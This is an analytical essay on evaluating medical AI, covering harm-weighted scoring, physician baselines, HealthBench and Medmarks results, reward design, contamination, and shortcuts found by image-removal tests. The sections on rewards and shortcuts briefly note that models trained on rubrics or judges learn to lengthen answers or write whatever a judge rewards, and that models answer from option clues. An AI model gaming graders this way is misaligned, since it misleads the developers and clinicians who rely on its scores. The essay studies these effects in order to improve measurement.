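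The second version, from 2026, has 1,100 test items, made up of the 100 cases and ten altered versions of each. A model judge compares free-text answers with the rated actions. According to Wu and colleagues, it agrees with physicians' grading about as well as physicians agree with each other. The main score is an F1 that weights errors by harm, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case calls for four actions, and omitting one would cause severe harm, another moderate harm, and each of the other two mild harm. The weights add up to 34, so a model that recommends only the most important action has a recall of 24/34, or 71 percent, while one that recommends only the other three has a recall of 10/34, or 29 percent. If all four actions had equal weight, the recalls would be 25 and 75 percent.

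The team also tested a penalty for answers longer than the longest expert answer, and it hardly changed the models' ranking. Length is therefore a smaller problem here than in HealthBench Hard, presumably because answers already lose points for harmful and uncertain recommendations.

The team chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of models stays stable around those values, not because of evidence that one severe harm is as bad as three moderate ones. The raters ignored costs to the health system, so an expensive test of little use loses points only if they considered its value uncertain or thought it medically harmful.

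Wu and colleagues warn against treating their harm rates as the rate at which patients would actually be harmed. A doctor might ignore the bad advice, or a missed test might have come back normal. The ratings are specialists' predictions of what an action or omission would do, and the paper reports no outcomes for the 100 patients that could be used to check those predictions.

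## Comparing AI with current clinical practice

An AI system that made 12 severe errors in 100 cases would be an improvement if doctors made 20. Any score needs a comparison like this, and Huang and colleagues wanted every suite to include comparisons with both the best AI system so far (the state of the art) and clinicians' normal work (the state of the practice).

### What each baseline can establish

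Comparing a new system with the best existing one shows whether developers have made technical progress, but a clinic also needs to know how the new system compares with its doctors. If earlier systems found 60 percent of cancers and a new one finds 70 percent, the technology has improved, but a clinic whose doctors find 85 percent has little use for it. Both comparisons are needed, because a system that beats the doctors could still be worse than a cheaper product the clinic already owns.

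Even a comparison between AI systems can test them under unequal conditions. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared general models such as GPT-5 with two products made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The researchers typed questions into the clinical products in a browser but queried the general models through an API. A peer reviewer objected that the browser versions may have hidden instructions and length limits. The researchers had little choice, because the clinical products offer no API. The comparison is fair for a doctor choosing between the products as sold, but it doesn't show that medical specialization is useless.

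The practice baseline is harder to define because practice varies by place and changes over time. The alternative to a skin-lesion system might be a dermatologist in a city but no specialist in a village. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which 72 percent of US doctors used AI in their clinical work, up from 48 percent a year earlier. A doctor working without AI therefore no longer represents current US practice well, although most published comparisons use one.

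### What clinicians lose in a test

Huang and colleagues thought it unfair to judge dermatologists on photographs alone, and doing so can change the result of a comparison with AI. In the earlier example, a dermatologist working from photographs found 30 of 33 melanomas and 17 of 97 moles suspicious, which is 20 errors and an accuracy of 85 percent. In a clinic, the dermatologist would biopsy the 47 suspicious lesions. If the pathologist diagnosed all of those correctly, only the three missed melanomas would remain as errors, and accuracy would rise to 98 percent. An AI system with 90 percent accuracy on the photographs would therefore be more accurate than the dermatologist in the test but less accurate than the dermatologist's normal procedure.

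A clinic could also biopsy the lesions that the AI system flags as suspicious. The fair comparison is between two complete procedures that both end in a biopsy, based on how many melanomas each one misses and how many harmless moles it sends to the pathologist. Giving the AI system and the clinician the same photograph is still useful because it tests only how well they read images, which a hospital needs to know if it wants software to sort photographs that patients send in.

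Other restrictions have similar effects. Without the patient's history, a dermatologist can't find out that a mole has doubled in size since the spring. A general internist who can't consult colleagues has to solve a rare case that would normally go to a specialist. The time allowed can bias the result in either direction, since a doctor with two minutes per case does worse than usual and one with unlimited time probably does better.

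*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in the journal *Nature Medicine*, lists eight recent comparisons of physicians and AI, with the limitations of each. The scores are percentages, and where a study reported several results, the table has one of them:

| Task | Physicians | AI | How the test differed from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in six written cases | 74 | 92 | Tidy summaries instead of raw notes |
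| Treatment decisions in five written cases | 35.7 | 43.7 | Selected information, revealed in steps |
| Right diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4 | 59.1 | Cases chosen to contain enough clues |
| Right diagnosis among three, text chat with actors | 76 | 90 | Physicians not used to text chat |
| Right diagnosis among three, chat with images and documents | 68 | 80 | No physical examination or body language |
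| Appropriate treatment plan at a first visit, text chat with actors | 72 | 95 | Unfamiliar chat, no chart to review |
| Second opinion on 76 real emergency cases | 55.3 | 67.1 | Text only, no scans |
| Diagnosis in a simulated emergency department, 311 cases | 78.1 | 87.8 | Patient's answers generated from discharge summaries |

The AI system was ahead in all eight studies. The comment cites them to show that models can match or outperform clinicians, so they may not be typical of such comparisons. But the systems tested were models such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and o1, which newer models have long surpassed, and repeating the studies today would probably show larger leads.

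The handicaps differ from row to row, so no single one explains the whole pattern. For example, unfamiliar chat software can't explain the second-opinion results in Brodeur and colleagues (2026), which were based on real emergency cases. There is now good evidence that AI reasons better than many physicians about a case that somebody has already written down. But none of the physicians in these studies could examine a patient, and some were working outside their usual field. The ten physicians in the simulated emergency department of Ferber and colleagues (2026) came from internal medicine, radiology, and the treatment of blood diseases and cancer, whereas a baseline for current practice in an emergency department would use emergency physicians.

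### Physicians alone and physicians as editors

OpenAI's HealthBench was released in May 2025 with a physician baseline. Some physicians wrote replies on their own, and others tried to improve a model's reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who edited replies from September 2024 models raised their scores, while physicians working alone scored lowest. Unedited replies from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored higher than the physicians' replies.

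DHInsights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) describes the 2024 result differently, saying that physician-written replies outperformed the models' replies. It doesn't report separate results for physicians who wrote alone and those who edited, so it is probably referring to the physicians who edited. It says that physicians' replies were no longer significantly better than those of the 2025 models.

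The editing experiment is more informative than the direct comparison of physicians and models, because it shows whether doctors can improve the models' replies. In 2024, the doctors' edits helped. By spring 2025, OpenAI's best score had risen from 0.32 (GPT-4o, August 2024) to 0.60 (o3), and the edits had stopped helping. One explanation is that the models no longer made mistakes that a physician could spot. Another is that the rubrics didn't reward the edits. Deleting three unnecessary warnings, for example, arguably improves a reply but can lose points if a rubric lists those warnings. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

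According to DHInsights, OpenAI concluded only that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark." It also noted that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified clinicians in the United States. The benchmark covers three kinds of clinical work: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, whereas language models generated most of those in the original HealthBench.

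The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidate conversations with the help of 190 physicians from 26 specialties. Each task has its own rubric, which physicians wrote, then reviewed, and finally adjudicated by settling what should count.

The tasks are meant to be difficult. The Decoder reports that about a third come from red teaming, in which doctors deliberately tried to make the models fail. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal share. For the baseline, physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and access to the internet. The overall scores were as follows:

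| Who or what wrote the reply | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4) | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians' score of 43.7 means that their replies earned less than half of the available points, which were based on other physicians' lists of what a good reply should contain. It doesn't mean that they got more than half of the medicine wrong, because a doctor who answers a colleague's question correctly in four sentences leaves out many things that another doctor would have mentioned.

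If single-task scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is a guess, an average over 525 tasks has a standard error of 30/√525, or 1.3 points, from chance variation between tasks. The tie between physicians and Gemini is then real. GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians is probably real but small, and the 15.3-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is far too large to be chance.

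About 11 of those 15 points separate the product from the model it runs on. ChatGPT for Clinicians can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, which presumably helps, but The Decoder notes that nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. The general models barely improved, with GPT-5.4 scoring only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5. The headline claim that AI beats doctors therefore rests mostly on one OpenAI product tested on OpenAI's own benchmark.

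### Later results from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports a comparison that avoids some of these problems. Physicians again wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access, but this time explicitly without AI. A separate panel of physicians, instead of a model judge, rated the replies on accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, those from GPT-5.5 Instant got higher ratings than those from physicians or older models. They also had fewer of certain failures, such as overlooking warning signs or not asking for missing information.

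The test used representative conversations rather than especially hard ones, which makes the result more relevant to ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters knew which replies came from a model, but they might have guessed, since a chatbot's reply is often easy to recognize. The physicians still had to work without AI, at a time when most American doctors were using it.

Scores for newer models can be wrong because it is easy to make mistakes when running a test. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The change log does not list the old values or show whether they were too high or too low. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing the correction, but readers had the wrong scores for a leading model for almost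 three weeks.

### When the developer writes the test

A company that develops a benchmark and the models it tests can favor itself without cheating, because its idea of a good answer influences both the rubrics and the models' training. The peer reviewer of Vishwanath and colleagues' paper made this argument about the original HealthBench, where OpenAI had supplied the benchmark, the judge (GPT-4.1) and one of the leading models (GPT-5). The reviewer expected the bias to be worst for subjective qualities such as communication and the handling of uncertainty. Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI and human health at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, similarly warned in HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* that using a model as the judge "may hide errors shared by both model and grader."

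Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argued in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that open frameworks allow other groups to share data sets and verify results. Other groups can verify the models' scores, but the physician baseline is much harder to check, because they would have to recruit physicians from many specialties and have them write hundreds of replies. Rerunning the benchmark also reproduces any bias in the rubrics.

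OpenAI cites MedHELM and Medmarks, independent suites on which its models also rank at the top. These rankings make it less likely that HealthBench Professional favors OpenAI's models over other companies'. So does the table of scores, where Claude Opus 4.7 is only 1.1 points behind GPT-5.4. But ranking models against each other provides no evidence that any of them outperforms a physician.

The best answer to the objection is an independent test with human raters, and Vishwanath and colleagues added one after the review. They took 100 questions that clinicians at the New York hospital system NYU Langone had put to an in-house GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians, who did not know which system had written which answer, rated the answers of six systems from 1 to 4:

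| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the clinical tools, so that ranking doesn't depend on OpenAI's rubrics. OpenAI's model had no significant advantage over its two main rivals. The team also replaced the single judge on HealthBench with a majority vote of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The reviewer called this an improvement but still wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement. That seems right, and claims about how well physicians perform should meet the same standard. The NYU questions would be a good test of physicians' answers, but the experiment tested six AI products and no physicians.

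### Cases chosen because models failed them

Choosing conversations that are hard for OpenAI's models should make those models look worse against physicians than they really are. Suppose a model and a group of physicians each fail 100 of 1,000 cases, and their failures are unrelated. A test maker picks 35 of the model's 100 failures and 90 of the other 900 cases, so the model's failures are 3.5 times as likely to be picked. The model now fails 35 of the 125 chosen cases, or 28 percent, while the physicians still fail about 10 percent.

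In practice the effect is smaller, since cases that are hard for a model are often hard for doctors too. The selection still probably put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage, and OpenAI can fairly say that beating physicians on such cases is more impressive than beating them on average ones. The selection may also have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models by a few points relative to Claude and Gemini, which would offset some of the home advantage.

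The argument is weaker for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Its developers knew where the models failed and could work on those failures before the launch. That is good engineering, but it removes the handicap. In any case, the scores don't measure everyday performance. Before the launch, doctors tried the product on 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6 percent of the replies safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that were not. This figure is hard to compare with the benchmark score of 59.0, because a reply can be safe and accurate and still omit half of what a rubric lists. The Decoder also gives no such figure for physicians' replies, so there is no baseline.

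### How much of a physician's work is a written reply?

In a consultation, a doctor can notice that a patient is short of breath, examine the abdomen, ask follow-up questions based on the patient's answers, and see the patient again later. A benchmark of written replies includes none of this. This is a serious objection to the original HealthBench, where many of the questions come from the public, and OpenAI conceded much of it.

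This objection is weaker for HealthBench Professional. Clinicians write letters and search the literature, and some answer colleagues' written questions about patients they have never met, which is where NOHARM's cases came from. A text box with internet access is close to normal conditions for this kind of work. The baseline favours the physicians by giving them unlimited time, which few doctors have when answering a message. But it also limits them, because they saw only what another clinician had typed and had no chart, no colleague to phone and no responsibility for what happened next.

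So "AI outperforms physicians" here means only that, on 525 difficult tasks, ChatGPT for Clinicians wrote replies that contained more of what physicians wanted to see than other physicians' replies did. A doctor could reasonably take this as a reason to let the product draft a referral letter or look up a guideline. But the result doesn't show that the product would do better than a doctor when seeing a patient in person, and a trial is needed to find out whether a doctor who uses the product does better than either alone.

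### Tests for medical superintelligence

Some researchers now want to test for medical superintelligence, roughly, AI that is better at medicine than the best doctors. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) summarizes a *Nature Medicine* comment as a call to evaluate such systems before hospitals deploy them, using standardized, task-based tests that reflect the complexity of real care.

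Comparing AI with clinicians on a suite of benchmarks could test a wider range of abilities than comparing their written replies. The benchmarks listed in the comment's supplement cover reading X-rays, avoiding harm, working inside a patient's electronic record, and reasoning under uncertainty. This breadth matters because performance on one ability is a poor predictor of performance on another. On NOHARM, for example, models' safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

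SCT-Bench, which tests reasoning under uncertainty, is unusual in scoring each answer by how many experts on a panel chose it. In each of its 750 questions, a model reads about a patient, receives a new piece of information, and judges whether a diagnosis or treatment has become more or less appropriate. Under the usual rule for such tests, if six of ten experts say "more likely", three say "no change" and one says "less likely", these answers earn 1, 1/2 and 1/6 of a point. This is a sensible way to handle honest disagreement, and it makes agreement with current practice part of the score.

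Scoring against a panel's answers also makes the test unsuitable for detecting superintelligence. A system that correctly answers "no change" when most of the panel is wrong gets half a point, while one that repeats the majority's mistake gets full marks. Rubrics written by physicians have a milder version of the same limit, since they can reward a reply for covering more than any one doctor would but not for an insight that none of the rubric's writers had. To show that a system is better than the best doctors, a test needs reference answers that don't depend on doctors' opinions at the time, such as a biopsy result or a diagnosis that became certain months later. No such answer exists for a referral letter, so the standard remains the judgment of the physicians who receive it.

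## Using a suite to design and train systems

Developers use benchmarks long before they have a finished system to compare with doctors. Huang and colleagues wanted developers to learn the clinical task from a suite and then test their system on it throughout development. Developers now also train language models on benchmark questions, using the score as the reward.

*Medmarks*, from the AI company Sophont, the research community MedARC and the computing company Prime Intellect, was designed for both testing and training. It combines 30 public benchmarks and tested 61 language models in 71 configurations, since some models ran at several settings. Every configuration took the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions and calculations. Twelve also took the open-ended benchmarks, where language models graded the answers.

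### Specifying the task and finding weak areas

A benchmark turns a broad goal, such as helping doctors with their notes, into a specific task by showing developers what a system will receive and what it must produce. In one Medmarks benchmark, the model receives a clinical note and must find and correct an error in it. Sometimes the test cases shape the whole design. For example, OpenClinicalAI can request examinations and refer unfamiliar patients to a clinician because its developers' own benchmark includes missing examinations and unfamiliar patients.

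A system designed or trained with a suite can end up fitting the suite better than it fits clinical work. The Medmarks team says its suite consists mostly of single questions with single answers, uses only text, and has few tests of safety or fairness. A developer who took it as a full description of clinical work would see little reason to build a system that asks patients questions.

Scoring rules can mislead developers too. In early runs, models lost points for correct answers in the wrong format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph instead of a short answer. The team therefore wrote a grading program that accepts the letter of the answer, its text, or both. Without it, a developer might have tried to improve a model's medical ability when the problem was its formatting.

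Because a suite covers many tasks, it can show where models are weak. The average score in Medmarks was 83 percent on public health questions, 78 on MedQA, 44 on medical calculations, and 24 on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. But a developer can't tell from a low score what to fix. The models did the medical calculations without a calculator, so giving them one might help more than further medical training.

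An apparent weakness can also come from the grader. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the checkable benchmarks but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, while OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b went from 11th to fourth. Gemini may really be worse at free-text answers. But OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was a judge on nearly all the open-ended benchmarks, and it may give higher scores to answers in the style of other OpenAI models. Most of these benchmarks also had a second judge from Google or xAI, which reduces the problem. A developer should still read some of the answers before retraining a model.

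### Choosing between versions

Many of a developer's decisions have little to do with medicine, such as how far to compress a model and how long to let it reason. Medmarks is useful here because the team tested several versions of the same models:

| Change | Effect on the checkable benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Compressing Qwen3 30B from 16 to 8 bits per number | Hardly any |
| Compressing it to 4 bits | Small but consistent loss |
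| Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss | Better on almost every benchmark |
| Using the reasoning versions of Ministral | Worse on almost every benchmark |
| Using the version of Qwen3 30B that also reads images | Worse |

Price did not reliably predict quality. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the other commercial models, but GPT-5.1, the cheapest, outperformed Grok 4.

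Companies that build products on other companies' models face this choice with every new release. Abridge, which sells AI software to health systems, says it tests each new model with its own clinical staff and partners before adopting it. Buyers without such a team may prefer a ready-made ranking, such as Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*. The index starts from a US database of occupations, uses benchmarks that resemble health workers' tasks, and weights each ability by how often those tasks require it. This seems better than MedHELM's equal weights, but half of the index comes from tests of office work, support tasks and general reasoning that don't appear to be specifically medical. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with 58 points, but a clinic that wants software for one job would learn more from the individual benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis points out.

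Picking the best of many versions also inflates its score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each would get 70 percent of questions right in the long run. On a test with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 73 percent. The effect is smaller if all versions fail on the same questions, but the developer should still test the winner on new cases.

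### Turning a benchmark into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. To use a benchmark for this, developers need an environment, a program that gives the model the questions and assigns each answer a numerical reward.

One common method compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Say a model attempts a dose calculation eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 3/8, so each right answer counts as 1 − 3/8 = +0.625 and each wrong answer as 0 − 3/8 = −0.375. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the three successful attempts.

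If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A saturated benchmark is therefore of little use for training models or ranking them. The same is true of a benchmark that is far too hard, as one like MedXpertQA is likely to be for small models.

All the benchmarks in Medmarks are available as environments, and eight of them have separate questions for training. As a demonstration, the team trained Qwen3 4B, a small general model, for 330 steps on three of the eight, each with a different kind of reward:

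- **MedCalc-Bench.** A program checks the result of a medical calculation.
- **MedMCQA.** The model gets the reward for choosing the correct option in an exam question.
- **MedCaseReasoning.** A model judge grades the answer to a diagnostic case.

The reward for calculations is the hardest for a model to earn without being able to calculate. A model can guess an exam answer or learn to write answers that a judge scores highly. In the experiment described earlier, for example, answers to HealthBench questions became two thirds longer during training on rubrics.

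Medmarks describes its training run as preliminary. The main text plots reward and test accuracy during the run, but it doesn't give scores from before and after or report whether the model improved on the other 27 benchmarks. The run therefore shows that the software works, but not that the training produced a better medical model. Showing that would require testing the trained model on tasks it wasn't trained on, ideally in a different format, such as writing a clinical note.

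### Medical models against general ones

Better evidence on medical training comes from models that companies had already adapted to medicine. Medmarks compares them with the general models they started from, using win rates on the checkable benchmarks:

| General model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
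| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

The paper concludes that medical models outperform their general counterparts. The two MedGemma comparisons support this well because they show gains on most of the benchmarks. The other comparisons are less convincing. In another of the paper's tables, AntAngelMed scores 0.489, almost the same as its general counterpart, Ling Flash, at 0.487. Baichuan-M2 reasons before it answers and Qwen2.5 does not, so medical training may not explain the difference in their scores. Baichuan-M3 does slightly worse than the model it is based on.

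On the open-ended benchmarks, though, Baichuan-M3 beat the same Qwen3 model by 0.568 to 0.516 and came third overall, behind two OpenAI models. Baichuan's developers trained the previous version with a large system of automatic graders. If they trained this one the same way, a gain on benchmarks scored by other automatic graders would be expected, though the model may also write better answers.

These results are compatible with Vishwanath and colleagues' finding that general models beat specialized clinical products. Medical training can improve a given model, but the largest general models start from a higher level. Such training therefore makes most sense for a hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers.

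### HealthBench as a target

OpenAI publishes HealthBench scores when it releases new models, so they show what happens to a score that a developer watches closely. The figures for the three oldest models in this table come from OpenAI's report on its gpt-oss models, and those for the three newest from the OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | HealthBench score | Average reply, in characters | Score adjusted for length |
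|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | – | – |
| o1 | 41.8 | – | – |
| o3 | 59.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 67 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

The score doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, then fell by about ten points. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has a lower unadjusted score than o3, from April 2025. Astra's health advice seems unlikely to be worse. On HealthBench Hard, it still beats o3 by 34.2 to 31.6.

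Shorter replies are a likely explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes running several models at different levels of wordiness to measure how much the score rises with length. On HealthBench, 500 extra characters added 2.99 points. At that rate, the ten-point fall corresponds to about 1,700 characters, so length alone would explain it if GPT-5's replies averaged around 3,400 characters. OpenAI may also have changed other conditions between the tests, such as how long the models could reason.

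In the table, OpenAI's length adjustment reverses the order of GPT-5.5 and Astra. It also adds points to replies under 2,000 characters. A 100-character reply gains 11 points on HealthBench and 15 on HealthBench Hard, whatever it advises, so a developer who used the adjusted score as a training reward could end up with a model that is too curt.

HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated, hardly has this problem, since 500 characters add just 0.2 points. But GPT-4o already scored 88.7 on it, and Astra scores 95.4 before adjustment. Models already meet most of the criteria that doctors agree on, so telling the models apart depends on the longer and more disputed lists.

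Measures that don't depend on the rubric help distinguish better care from a better fit to the rubric. OpenAI found that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, including on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Its adjusted HealthBench score was only 3.6 points higher. A model with web access checked the facts, so this measure is imperfect too. But it suggests that HealthBench now misses some real improvements, just as it earlier rewarded some apparent improvements that were only extra text.

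HealthBench Professional still distinguishes between the models. After adjustment for length, GPT-5.5 scores 51.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5 and Astra 64.7. Astra's replies are also shorter than those of GPT-5.5, so longer replies can't explain its lead. OpenAI says that gains on this benchmark predict gains on its other, held-out evaluations much better than gains on the older versions do. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

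A summary score can hide large differences between models. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 Instant, its free model, performed similarly to its latest frontier models on an aggregate of health evaluations that included HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's later system cards put GPT-5.5 Instant at 38.4 on that benchmark, more than 13 points below GPT-5.5. The company may have tested different versions or settings, but anyone choosing between the two models should look at the separate scores.

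### Contamination and saturation

A score can also rise because the model was trained on the answers. Suppose a model can work out 70 percent of the questions in a test, and a fifth of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it reproduces all of those answers, it will score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100, or 76 percent. The extra 6 points will not carry over to new patients.

This can happen without cheating, because training data include public exam questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives this as a reason to be cautious about the comparison by Vishwanath and colleagues. The MedCheck audit found that the makers of 49 of 56 benchmarks did nothing about it.

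Training on a benchmark's official training questions is legitimate, but it has a milder form of the same effect. A model trained on thousands of MedQA questions learns how the exam's writers phrase a case and what their wrong options look like. Its test score therefore overstates how well it would do if the same medical knowledge were tested in another form.

Saturation is easy to recognize on MedQA, but a benchmark can also saturate far below 100 percent. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where the remaining differences reflect inconsistent grading more than ability. This is plausible because physicians disagree on more than a fifth of the verdicts. The ceiling isn't fixed, however, since GPT-5's unadjusted score of 67 shows that longer replies could still earn more points.

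Past a certain level, a better model may score lower. Medmarks notes that some new models can correct poor reference answers. A strict grader would mark such a correction as an error, and training with that grader would teach the model to repeat the reference answer's mistake.

### Stress tests with missing and altered images

A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without the ability the question is meant to test. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked for shortcuts in benchmarks that combine text with medical images. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, but the results here are from the earlier preprint.

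In the first test, they gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, then repeated the questions without the images. The scores are percentages:

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
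| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

Much of this is a fault of the benchmarks rather than the models, because the questions describe the patient in words and a doctor could often make the diagnosis from the description too. But GPT-5 loses less than 4 points on the JAMA questions without the images, so a developer who used those questions to improve a model's reading of images would be measuring something else.

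The team then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would average 35 correct answers (20 percent). GPT-5 got 66 right (37.7 percent), a difference too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent because it usually refused to answer, which would be right in a clinic but earns no points on the benchmark.

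To find out how the models were guessing, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly 20 percent, which is chance. So the original set of options must have contained a clue. GPT-5 may have remembered that set from the internet, or it may have worked out which diagnosis the question's writer had started from when choosing the other four. Either would be a shortcut, but only the first is contamination, and the experiment doesn't show which one GPT-5 used. It would also help to know how well physicians guess from the options alone.

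When GPT-5 could see the image, the same change instead raised its score from 66.3 to 90.9 percent, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out. This result favors the model, though the preprint's title does not reflect it. On identical questions, GPT-5 scored 20 percent without the image and 91 percent with it, so it clearly used the image.

Another test by Gu and colleagues supports a similar reading. They took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5. Gu and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely on learned links between images and answers. But if GPT-5 had simply repeated its old answers, it could have scored at most 16.7 percent. It therefore switched to the new correct answer in many cases, though it still got nearly half wrong. Some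 of the new images may also have been harder to read, as the team acknowledges.

The evidence on the order of the answer options is weaker. After Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without images and eight more right with images. They attribute the loss to shortcuts and the gain partly to chance, though the two are almost the same size. But all the models did worse after the shuffle when they had no images, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the loss.

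Medmarks tested this better by also repeating a test without shuffling. On M-ARC, a small set of medical reasoning questions, Grok 4's best and worst scores differed by 11 points when the order of the options varied and by 2 points when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 5 and 3 points. The order of the options therefore had a large effect on Grok 4's scores and very little on GPT-5.1's.

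The models in the preprint are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones read images better. Gu and colleagues found that performance improved from one generation to the next even on the stress tests. Their criticism of the benchmarks doesn't depend on the age of the models, because a question that a model can answer without the image is a bad test of image reading.

### Hidden, renewed and altered tests

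Hidden test sets, such as MedHELM's private ones, are the strongest protection against contamination, but they can still contain shortcuts, like answer options that give away the correct answer. They also become less protective with repeated use. A developer who submits 20 versions and keeps the best one is selecting for luck on those particular questions, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

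Renewing the test deals with both contamination and saturation, but it takes work. OpenAI needed 190 physicians for HealthBench Professional. In *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) propose a less laborious method for cancer scans, generating the questions automatically from clinical reports. They cite the risk that public benchmarks have leaked into training data. A hospital could use such a method to make a new test from last month's reports, which no model can have been trained on. Any mistake in a report would become a mistake in the reference answer, so somebody would still have to check a sample.

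Renewing a benchmark also interrupts the record of progress. For example, Astra's 64.7 on HealthBench Professional can't be compared with GPT-4o's 32.0 on HealthBench. Benchmark makers can solve this by running a few old models on each new version, as long as companies still offer those models.

Of the three remedies, altering copies of test cases takes the least effort and is the only one aimed directly at shortcuts. Shuffling options or removing an image takes a few lines of code. Changing a case so that the correct answer changes is much more informative, but a clinician has to confirm the new answer and make sure the case hasn't become harder. Fixed alterations will eventually end up in training data. MCML (2026), a machine-learning center in Munich, recommends dynamic red teaming, a method from a study in *Nature Health* that keeps changing the test to reveal weaknesses fixed benchmarks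 may overlook.

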